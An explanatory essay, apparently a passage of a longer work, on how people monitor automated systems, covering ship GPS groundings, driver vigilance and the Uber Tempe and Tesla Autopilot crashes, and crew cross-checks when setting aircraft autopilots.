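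The crew had also learned from experience to look for the wrong sign. The ship's structure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The radar map then jumped about, and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The cruise line had moved the antenna in February 1995 to reduce these interruptions. Lützhöft and Dekker think the crew had come to believe that "a stable map is a good map". Dead reckoning produced a very stable map. The NTSB adds that the officers had often seen "SOL" and "DR" during such interruptions and may have learned to pay them little attention.

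Degani emphasizes the map more. The map took the ship's position from the receiver that had lost its satellite signal, so it showed the ship on its planned route while the ship was actually approaching the shoals.

The design explanation is stronger for the first 30 hours. The master and all three watch officers missed the same two labels, so one person's carelessness can't be the whole reason. None of them had served on a ship with this kind of integrated bridge before or received formal classroom or simulator training on it. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

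Design explains less about the last two hours. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the second officer overlooked no warnings, because nothing seemed like a warning to him. They suggest that when he reported passing the buoy, he may have meant only that the ship had passed its position. They may be right about what he was thinking, but the ship's written procedures told him to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time. He had noticed that the buoy was missing, which was enough for him to follow that rule even if he felt no alarm and didn't suspect the GPS.

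### What an independent position would have shown

The Loran-C receiver was next to the GPS receiver. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and after the grounding it showed the ship's correct position. Near Bermuda the two receivers normally differed by half a mile to a mile, so the first hour or two of drift would have been hard to detect. By about 17:00 on 9 June, more than 29 hours before the grounding, the drift alone would have reached two miles, twice the largest normal difference.

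The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, which by then should have put the Loran-C position about 14 miles west-southwest of the GPS position. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that judging a distance from two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes real mental effort. Even so, 14 miles west is about 18 minutes of longitude at that latitude, so the figures should have differed noticeably. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

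Water depth was another independent source of information. The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still set to zero, the setting for harbours. If it had been set to three metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB recommended that STN Atlas design its systems to compare independent receivers automatically and alert the crew to changes in accuracy. An alarm limit of 200 metres would have caused constant false alarms near Bermuda, where a one-mile disagreement between receivers was normal, but a two-mile limit would probably have alerted the crew by the first evening.

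It also recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025), condensed from a Swedish investigation, shows the limits of that remedy. On a passenger ferry, repeated alarms warned of a GPS fault for about ten minutes during a 02:00 change of watch. The crew acknowledged them but did nothing more, and the electronic chart continued on dead reckoning.

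At 05:13 the ferry struck a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. The master came to the bridge and looked at the electronic chart, which showed the ship on its planned route. He ordered a new heading, and the ship ran aground again 11 minutes later. One radar had labelled its position "Dead Reckoned", but nobody checked that position against another instrument. The crew believed they were in deep water until the master called a rescue centre, where an operator checked the ship's track and told him where he was.

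## Drivers supervising partially automated cars

The driver of a partially automated car may have a few seconds to notice a problem, while the officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day. Such a car steers within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the car can't handle the situation. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.

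The car can't warn the driver of a hazard that its sensors haven't recognised. The driver, who until then has had nothing to do except watch, has to spot the hazard, realise that the car won't deal with it, and brake or steer in time.

### Looking for badly stopped cars

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. Participants also found the watching demanding and stressful.

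Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarises a later experiment in which the same researchers varied how demanding the monitoring was. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them young, travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road and passed cars stopped at junctions. About 5% of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation couldn't detect these hazards, so drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Stopped cars appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the other half. The cars either alternated between left and right or appeared on an unpredictable side.

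Drivers missed more of the dangerous cars when cars came faster or from an unpredictable side. Detection also declined over time, mostly between the first and second ten minutes. In the hardest version, it fell by 20% between the first ten minutes and the last, compared with 6% in the easiest. False alarms fell too, so drivers had become stricter about what they reported, but their calculated sensitivity (their ability to tell dangerous cars from safe ones) also declined. They rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration well above the middle of the scale.

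Greenlee and colleagues conclude that supervising the car overloads drivers rather than boring them. Drivers did worse in the harder versions of the task, which fits this conclusion, but a harder task can produce more misses without exhausting anyone. A steeper decline in performance over time in the harder versions would be better evidence. The average decline was steeper in those versions, but with only 15 drivers in each version the difference was not statistically significant.

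The task was also unlike ordinary driving. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second, whereas most real hazards stay in view much longer. The faster version contained 64 dangerous cars in 40 minutes, and drivers of cars on sale would have to intervene far less often than that. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues took this kind of measurement to real roads by giving a detection task to people driving four different cars. The driving was realistic, but responding to an experimenter's signal is only an indirect test of whether a driver would notice a stalled lorry.

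An older experiment used a single, more natural failure. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, put 20 people in a simulated car that could drive itself in a close line of traffic. When the automation failed, only half the drivers took over the speed control, which they had to do to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from the vehicle in front.

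With 20 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Some of the failures to act may also have been reasonable mistakes. In some test rides the automation deliberately followed the car ahead by only a quarter of a second, so a tiny gap may not have looked like a malfunction. De Waard and colleagues recommended that designers make failures obvious and not give the driver a passive role if they expect the driver to take over.

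### The Tempe collision

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, just like the driver of a partially automated car that people can buy. Unlike those cars, the test car had software that was meant to eventually drive its route without human help.

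The table covers the last six seconds, based on the data and video in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Nothing relevant | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
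| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision with a bicycle and held back its brakes for one second | Still looking down |
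| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman in good time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

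Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car slowed only gradually. In effect, Uber gave the system a strict response criterion and left the operator to catch its misses unaided, since the delay itself set off no alert.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

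The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the collision. On the same stretch of road on an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that just before the collision she was using a tablet Uber had installed to record test events, but the tablet's data show that she wasn't.

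Uber banned phone use and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

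About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person used to record unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that the new tablet made this simple enough for the operator to do. The change let Uber test more cars, but it also meant that the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job and had no colleague beside her who might have objected to the television show.

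The NTSB calls the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but she had put her phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply drift out of boredom. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which may have taught her that looking away had no consequences. The lack of supervision would have taught her the same thing.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

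### A time budget at 44 mph

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. At 44 mph the car covered 19.7 metres every second. Police tests showed that it could brake on that road at 0.92 g, or about 9.02 metres per second squared, so the distance it needed to stop was

19.7² ÷ (2 × 9.02) ≈ 21.5 metres.

The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and the woman had just entered the neighbouring lane. An operator looking at the road would then have had

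(74 − 21.5) ÷ 19.7 ≈ 2.7 seconds

before she had to be braking at full force. The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds for the same moment. It subtracts the time the car needs to stop from the time left until impact, which ignores the fact that a braking car takes longer to get there. Allowing for an operator who might have seen the woman before the end of the curve, the agency estimates that she would have had two to four seconds.

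Drivers need some of this time to notice and understand a hazard. In MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, people watched short clips of road scenes and needed up to 0.6 seconds of video to take in a hazard and respond. That doesn't include the time it takes to look up from a phone or turn a wheel. If the operator needed half a second for her eyes to reach the woman, 0.6 seconds to understand the situation and another half second to press the brake, she would have used 1.6 of her 2.7 seconds.

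Someone supervising automation must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber's system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually, so it needed about 41 metres to stop. If the operator saw the woman at once but trusted the system until it could no longer stop, she would have had

(41 − 21.5) ÷ 19.7 ≈ 1.0 second

left. Pressing the brake would take half of that, leaving half a second to realise that the car wasn't slowing down. Uber encouraged this kind of waiting, because it expected operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent.

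The operator looked up when the car was about 18 metres from the woman. The car needed about 20 metres to stop, so instant braking would have made the impact much slower but could not have stopped the car before it reached her.

### Autopilot crashes with the hazard in view

The Tempe crash involved one operator and an experimental car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot to learn whether ordinary drivers also miss hazards they have time to see. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which somebody initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 13 of those 211 crashes were fatal.

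For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in eight.

At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. With the same grip as in Tempe, it needs about 54 metres to stop, so a driver who can see a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead has more than three seconds to notice it and start braking. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

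NHTSA's other investigations of Autopilot found similar delays. After a fatal crash in 2016, NHTSA calculated that the driver should have been able to see the lorry he hit for at least seven seconds. NHTSA later examined 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In those with video, the scene had been visible for an average of about eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before the crash, too late to warn the driver.

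These figures don't show how often drivers fail to intervene, because an investigation of crashes leaves out every driver who saw the stopped lorry and braked. They also don't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla's own data don't settle that question either, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. But the figures do show that in many of the crashes, a driver could have reacted in time.

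The design was partly to blame. Autopilot checked whether drivers were engaged, and the drivers who crashed had met its requirements. It also resisted manual steering, and switched off automatic steering if the driver pushed harder. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatic steering. NHTSA thought that Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the car too much.

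In another 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the automatic speed control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane, usually within five seconds. Like the crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007, these drivers were probably mistaken about which mode the automation was in.

### Tesla's recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot, using a software update to add more controls and alerts. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it conceded in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls might sometimes be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, citing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

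It immediately opened another investigation, into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports that cars had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. Watching for these errors may be harder than watching for a stopped lorry, because the car itself creates the danger. The driver can see a red light from far away but can't yet tell whether the car will stop for it, so the time available to intervene starts only when the car fails to slow down.

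### Reminding drivers to pay attention

Partially automated cars can monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Some systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to see where the driver is looking. When the driver appears inattentive, the car flashes a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the automation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published a field study of these reminders in 2024. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and covered about 12,000 miles with the system on. They received nearly 3,900 warnings, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of them, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register.

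Drivers usually responded to reminders within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, which showed that they had noticed the reminder but not that they were watching the road. As they gained experience, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also learned how long they had before the next reminder and used that time for other activities.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to get around than a steering-wheel sensor, which responds to a nudge. It is also a better measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. But a driver can look straight at a hazard and still not act.

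### Eyes on the hazard

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes a closed-track experiment in which drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes while following another vehicle. The lead vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag directly ahead, which the automation did not avoid.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities beforehand did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

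A test track may exaggerate the effect, because people can reasonably assume that researchers won't let them come to harm. Still, the reminders raised drivers' chance of looking to almost 1, while their chance of then acting in time remained about 0.72.

In other cases the driver may look in the right direction but fail to notice the object, like the people who missed the gorilla suit. This effect is called inattentional blindness. In three later experiments with about 1,500 people in total, those who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared. Showing it for two or three times as long barely increased the share who noticed. If the same is true on the road, a driver who has missed a stopped lorry in the first two seconds may gain little from the next eight, at least until it appears large enough to draw their attention.

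Noticing one hazard can also make a driver miss another. NC State's *When you spot one driving hazard you may be missing another* (2019) describes an experiment in which people had up to five seconds to search each traffic scene for hazards. When they expected few hazards, they were 18% less likely to identify an inconspicuous one if the scene also contained a second hazard. A camera aimed at the driver's face would not detect this kind of error, because the driver would still look attentive.

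The length of time a driver looks away is also an imperfect measure of readiness. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, a 2016 engineering paper, found that time with eyes off the road did not change how well drivers detected imminent hazards. This suggests that a driver who has just looked back at the road is not necessarily less ready than one who has been watching it for ten minutes. Looking away is still unsafe, as the Tempe crash shows.

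### Rules for watching the driver

Regulators have nevertheless made gaze monitoring a standard feature. European Union rules require a distraction warning in new car models from July 2024 and in all newly registered cars from July 2026. Above 50 kilometres per hour, the car must warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds. A United Nations regulation that took effect in September 2024 requires cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision to check the driver's eyes as well as hands. The United States has relied more on investigations and recalls.

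The European limit would have given the Tempe operator little help in the final seconds. She looked down about six seconds before impact, so the warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before it, with the car 46 metres away. The car needed part of that distance to brake, which would have left her about 1.2 seconds to look up, find the pedestrian, understand the danger and press the brake. Under the assumptions above, the last two steps alone take about 1.1 seconds.

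Most of her earlier glances would not have triggered a warning. She looked down 23 times in nearly three minutes, and at least 16 of those glances lasted less than three seconds. A system that added up the glances, or a supervisor who watched three minutes of video, could have detected the pattern well before the woman stepped into the road.

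## Catching errors while an autopilot is being set

Unlike the driver of a partially automated car, a crew that sets the wrong altitude on its autopilot often has several minutes to notice, and the wrong number stays on display in front of both pilots. But pilots miss a lot while monitoring descents, so airlines also try to catch the error while the crew is setting the autopilot, before the aircraft follows the wrong setting.

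The human factors researcher Earl Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, described defences against error as a series of imperfect filters. When a crew sets an autopilot, its instruction passes through several filters in quick succession. Each filter compares a different pair of things, so a later one may catch an error that an earlier one missed.

### From the clearance to the mode label

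Pilots give the autopilot short-term instructions, such as a new heading or altitude, with knobs and buttons on a panel below the windscreen. They change the rest of the flight by typing into the flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route. Either way, the autopilot needs a target, such as 11,000 feet, and a mode, which determines whether and how it acts on the target.

The instruction usually starts with a clearance, in which an air traffic controller tells the crew what route, heading or altitude to fly. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), an industry working group lists what each pilot should do when a controller orders a turn, and it gives similar advice for changes of altitude. With the autopilot on, a crew sets a new altitude roughly like this:

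1. Both pilots listen to the clearance.
2. The pilot monitoring reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes.
3. The pilot flying dials the altitude into a small window on the panel.
4. Both pilots point at the number and confirm it.
5. The pilot flying selects a mode, which activates the instruction.
6. Both pilots read the label that shows which mode the autopilot is in.

After turning the knob and pressing the button, pilots watch the instruments to see whether the aircraft does what they asked. Those two actions are only a small part of the procedure, and most of the rest is checking. When one pilot is flying by hand, the other turns the knob and selects the mode, but both still check.

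Airlines also use shorter, more general procedures that pilots can apply to any instruction. RASG-PA's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2022), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, defines two of them:

- "Confirm, activate, monitor, intervene" is for the pilot flying, who confirms an entry in the flight management system with the other pilot, activates it, monitors the mode labels to make sure the autopilot performs as desired, and intervenes if necessary.
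- "Verbalize, verify, monitor" is for both pilots. The advisory doesn't spell out the three verbs, but its other recommendations suggest that pilots should say a change aloud, check that the system has accepted it, and watch the result.

Under "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene," the other pilot agrees to an entry before it is activated, so if they catch a mistake at that point, the crew only has to retype the entry. "Verbalize, verify, monitor" doesn't by itself specify whether verification comes before activation, although RASG-PA separately advises pilots to speak before they execute anything that changes the flight path.

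Nobody seems to claim to have invented either procedure. RASG-PA says that various air operators developed them. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023), from Thailand's civil aviation authority (CAAT), uses nearly the same words and credits "various air carriers". RASG-PA also cites a 2008 document of the same title from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American safety group, so the procedures may be at least that old.

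RASG-PA also says that such procedures have been shown to help crews, but it gives no measurements. It had already issued an advisory on the subject in 2012, and addressed the subject again because recent studies suggested the problem persisted.

Under this guidance, pilots who doubt what the automation is doing should first get the aircraft flying properly, by switching to a simpler mode or flying by hand, and only then correct the instruction. Wiener reproduces a pilot's report of what can happen otherwise. A captain and a first officer disagreed about how to make the computer begin a descent early enough. The captain wanted to program in the use of anti-ice equipment, and the first officer wanted to enter a point five miles short of the real one. While they discussed this and made programming errors, the aircraft stayed level. It then had to dive steeply and still crossed the real point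 250 to 500 feet too high.

### Cleared to 11,000 feet

Suppose a controller clears a crew to descend from 15,000 to 11,000 feet, and the pilot flying dials 10,000. If nobody notices, the autopilot will descend smoothly through 11,000 feet and level off at 10,000, where there may be other traffic. The chime that normally sounds 1,000 feet before the selected altitude will sound at 11,000 feet. Because the chime and the autopilot both use the mistaken setting, they will match each other but both be wrong, like the map and the chart on the Royal Majesty.

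An analysis by the FAA and the airline USAir attributed nearly 40% of altitude deviations to crews that set 10,000 feet when the controller had assigned 11,000, or the reverse.

The pilot may have turned the knob one click too far. In that case both pilots heard 11,000 and read it back correctly, so the controller had nothing to correct. The other pilot can catch the slip by comparing the altitude window with the clearance. Listening is not enough, because the pilot flying may say the altitude they meant to dial, "eleven thousand", while the window shows 10,000.

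The pilot monitoring may also mishear a clearance to 11,000 feet and read back "ten thousand". The controller can catch the error, and so can the pilot flying, if they heard 11,000. But if the pilot flying was talking to the cabin crew and relies on what their colleague says, the altitude in the window will match what they were told, so confirming it won't reveal the error.

If both pilots misheard the instruction, perhaps because they were expecting 10,000, everything they compare inside the cockpit will match. At the instruction stage, only the controller who hears the readback can still catch the error.

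The crew may also dial 11,000 feet correctly but leave the autopilot in a mode that holds 15,000. The readback and the altitude window are both correct, so only the mode label can reveal the error before the aircraft fails to descend.

| What went wrong | Controller hears the readback | Both pilots compare the window with the clearance | Both pilots read the mode label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
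| A slip of the hand | No help, because the readback was correct | Can catch it | No help |
| One pilot misheard | Can catch it | Can catch it if the other pilot heard correctly | No help |
| Both pilots misheard | Can catch it | No help | No help |
| Right altitude, wrong mode | No help | No help | Can catch it |

Reading the label helps only if the pilots take in what it implies. The nine 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing may not have done so.

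In another report from Wiener's collection, a captain set the correct value but selected the wrong mode. His aircraft was approaching Atlanta with its autopilot following the radio beam that leads to the runway. He turned a knob to set 340 degrees, the heading the crew would need if they had to abandon the landing. He also unknowingly pushed the knob in slightly, which made the autopilot stop following the beam and hold the aircraft's present heading. The mode label changed, but neither pilot noticed.

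The aircraft drifted towards the approach path of a parallel runway. The navigation display was on a 20-mile scale, too coarse to show the drift. The first officer realised something was wrong only when the aircraft did not descend when it should have. He then read the label, disconnected the autopilot and turned back, just as the controller called to say they were off course. Two pilots checking only that the knob was set to 340 would have found nothing wrong.

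A crew can repeat every word of a clearance correctly and still misunderstand it. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, describe a flight climbing through 9,000 feet whose first officer accepted a speed restriction of 270 knots above 10,000 feet. The captain programmed 270 knots and executed it, and the aircraft immediately accelerated, breaking the 250-knot limit that applies below 10,000 feet.

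A perfect readback would not have revealed that misunderstanding. If the captain had said "accelerating to 270 now" before making the change, the first officer could have objected to the timing. But if both had misunderstood the restriction in the same way, neither would have had a reason to object.

### Checking against a stated intention

In 1994 the psychologist Abigail Sellen distinguished several ways people discover their own everyday errors. They may notice that an action is not the one they intended or notice its outcome, or something may stop them from going further, as when the wrong key won't turn in a lock.

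An autopilot seldom stops a pilot from entering the wrong altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation guide, automated systems accept incorrect entries that meet certain criteria, and an autopilot will accept 10,000 feet as readily as 11,000. The flight path is also a poor cue, because it doesn't show the error until the aircraft should be levelling off. At 13,000 feet, an aircraft descending to 10,000 by mistake is on the same path as one correctly descending to 11,000. At 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 300 feet too low nine seconds after passing 11,000.

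A pilot who dials the wrong altitude into the autopilot can catch the slip by looking at the display again, but they already believe they dialled the right one. A colleague who knows the intended altitude can compare it with the number displayed.

The colleague's task is much easier than monitoring the descent. They know to look when they see the other pilot's hand on the knob, so they don't have to stay alert for a rare event. They only have to compare two numbers, rather than work out what the aircraft should be doing at that moment. The clearance is also only a few seconds old, so they are less likely to have forgotten it.

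This explanation of why an early check can catch errors that later monitoring misses is an inference, because Sellen studied individuals' everyday errors, not crews who stated their intentions to each other. The reasoning is strongest for slips of the hand, where the crew intends the right setting but enters the wrong one.

In Nadine Sarter and Heather Alexander's analysis of pilots' incident reports, published in 2000, most of the incidents involved lapses, in which somebody failed to do something necessary, or mistakes, in which they formed the wrong intention or chose the wrong strategy. This suggests that slips are not the main problem. If a pilot has formed the wrong intention, checking the setting against it will only confirm the mistake. Saying the intention aloud may still help, because the other pilot can then disagree with it.

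Incident reports can't show how common slips are in the cockpit, though, because a crew that dials the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has no incident to report. Slips might be rarer in the reports partly because crews catch them so easily.

### Readbacks, pointing and altitude calls

The FAA and USAir analysis also attributed about 70% of altitude deviations to miscommunication between pilots and controllers. If that is right, checking the altitude window would miss many of the errors, because the crew already had the wrong altitude in mind.

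Readbacks are the main defence against such errors. When Kim Cardosi analysed recordings of American air traffic control in the 1990s, she found mistakes in fewer than 1% of readbacks, but controllers did not correct all these mistakes. Controllers who hear a hundred correct readbacks for every wrong one may become reluctant to report an error, like the observers in the experiments on rare signals. They also know what instruction they gave, so they can easily hear it in the readback even when the pilot said something else.

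More readbacks would not necessarily help. Wiener called a detailed readback an effective cross-check but warned that every extra message adds to radio congestion, which can cause communication errors. The Flight Safety Foundation guide focuses instead on listening. It recommends that both pilots hear each clearance, that the monitoring pilot write down complicated ones, and that the crew ask the controller again if there is any doubt or if only one pilot was listening.

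Once the crew has understood the clearance, pointing can help them set it correctly. The guide recommends "double pointing", in which one pilot points at the new altitude and the other confirms it aloud. At some airlines, the second pilot points as well. This is meant to keep the pilots from looking at the window without taking in the number.

Japanese railway workers have long used a similar method called pointing and calling. A driver points at a signal, for example, and says aloud what it shows. In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested the method on a simple task. People made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they neither pointed nor spoke, 1.5 when they only pointed, 1.0 when they only spoke and 0.38 when they did both. Doing both reduced errors by about 84% compared with doing neither.

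If pointing and speaking each reduced errors by the same proportion whether or not people did the other, the expected rate for both together would be

1.5 × 1.0 ÷ 2.38 ≈ 0.63 errors per 100 actions.

The measured rate was lower than that, so combining them may have some extra benefit. But this was a simple laboratory task, closer to turning a knob than to understanding a clearance. It can't show whether the gesture still makes people look carefully after they have done it every working day for ten years.

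Altitude-awareness programmes combine several of these checks. Pilots confirm each new altitude together and call out when they have 1,000 feet to go. Airlines that introduced such programmes reported fewer altitude deviations, but comparing the years before and after can't show how much of the drop came from the procedures rather than from the publicity around them, new equipment or changes in what pilots chose to report.

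The 1,000-foot call is also less dependable than the procedure implies. Dismukes and Berman estimated that pilots on ordinary flights missed it about a third of the time (compared with 25% of callouts in the simulator), counting as missed any call they made only after the chime prompted them. The chime still alerts the crew, but a call it prompts is not an independent check on the chime.

Dismukes and Berman suggest that airlines might accept that the chime will often come before the call, and focus on preventing errors when pilots set the altitude and on helping them understand mode changes. The Flight Safety Foundation guide instead recommends ways to strengthen the call. Crews would do nothing unrelated to the flight path in the last 1,000 feet, and the pilot flying would add the mode they expect, for example "1,000 to go, expect ALT HOLD". Naming the mode at least requires the pilot to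 think about what the autopilot will do next. But it also lengthens a call that busy pilots already miss, and the guide offers no trial of whether they would make the new call more often.

### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Dismukes and Berman's figures come from 60 flights at three airlines. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat and noted every departure from the written procedures that he could see, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight.

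| Type of procedure | Deviations | Caught | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Other procedures | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Many of the deviations were trivial and some were sensible, as when a pilot answered the radio and made a callout late, so the 18% is not the share of dangerous errors that crews caught. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 items to read out or answer, so crews probably deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities to do so. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the 518 deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard, but 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a badly configured system.

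Other studies found that crews caught a higher share of errors. Observers in an earlier study of airline flights reported 36%, and a simulator study found 63%. Berman deliberately recorded very minor deviations that crews may not have thought worth correcting, so his lower figure doesn't show that the crews in his study were worse at catching errors.

Some types of deviation were caught far more often than others. Pilots made 18 errors on the panel used to set the autopilot, and somebody caught 14 of them. Pilots also omitted 113 required verifications, and somebody caught only one of those omissions. On one flight, for instance, a controller cleared the crew to descend from about 31,000 feet to 24,000. The first officer set and announced the new altitude, but the captain was distracted by conversation and didn't check it.

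If nobody checks the altitude, the flight usually continues exactly as it would have after a careful check, because the altitude is nearly always right. A wrong altitude remains visible in the window and eventually affects the aircraft, but a missed check leaves no trace, so the pilots get little warning that one of their safeguards has stopped working.

The 14 catches are encouraging, but 18 errors are too few for a precise estimate. Some of the errors may have been caught by controllers, or only after the aircraft had begun to do the wrong thing. The count also leaves out any error that both the crew and Berman missed.

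Berman was the only observer, so he had no second record to compare with his own. He judged whether pilots were looking at something by the direction of their heads, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. He also could not tell whether a crew had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet.

Rank seems to affect how often monitoring pilots point out errors. When captains were monitoring, they pointed out 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, but monitoring first officers pointed out only 12.1% of the captain's. First officers may notice less, or they may be less willing to correct a superior. In earlier simulator studies, pilots of both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the error seemed too minor to mention. The second most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it. First officers also tended to hint at a problem, whereas captains gave orders.

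"Confirm, activate, monitor, intervene" may reduce this difficulty, because the captain has to ask for confirmation and the first officer can raise a doubt without seeming to interrupt. But it can help only if the captain waits for the answer. On one of the 60 flights, a captain entered and executed a route change before the first officer confirmed it. On another, a first officer prepared a change and paused so the captain could examine it, and the crew did the same for every such entry for the rest of the flight.

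### How checks become recitation

In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation switched to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots should have returned it to automatic, but they missed the setting while preparing the cockpit and during the checklists before starting the engines and after take-off. They then misinterpreted the cabin pressure warning and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. The autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died.

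The pilots had three chances to find one wrong setting, but repeated checks can fail for the same reason. Berman and Dismukes illustrate this with a captain who glances over the air panel, which has six switches and two rotary selectors, and sees nothing unusual. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at the landing altitude selector and answers "Set". The captain would give the same answer even if one of the switches were in the wrong position.

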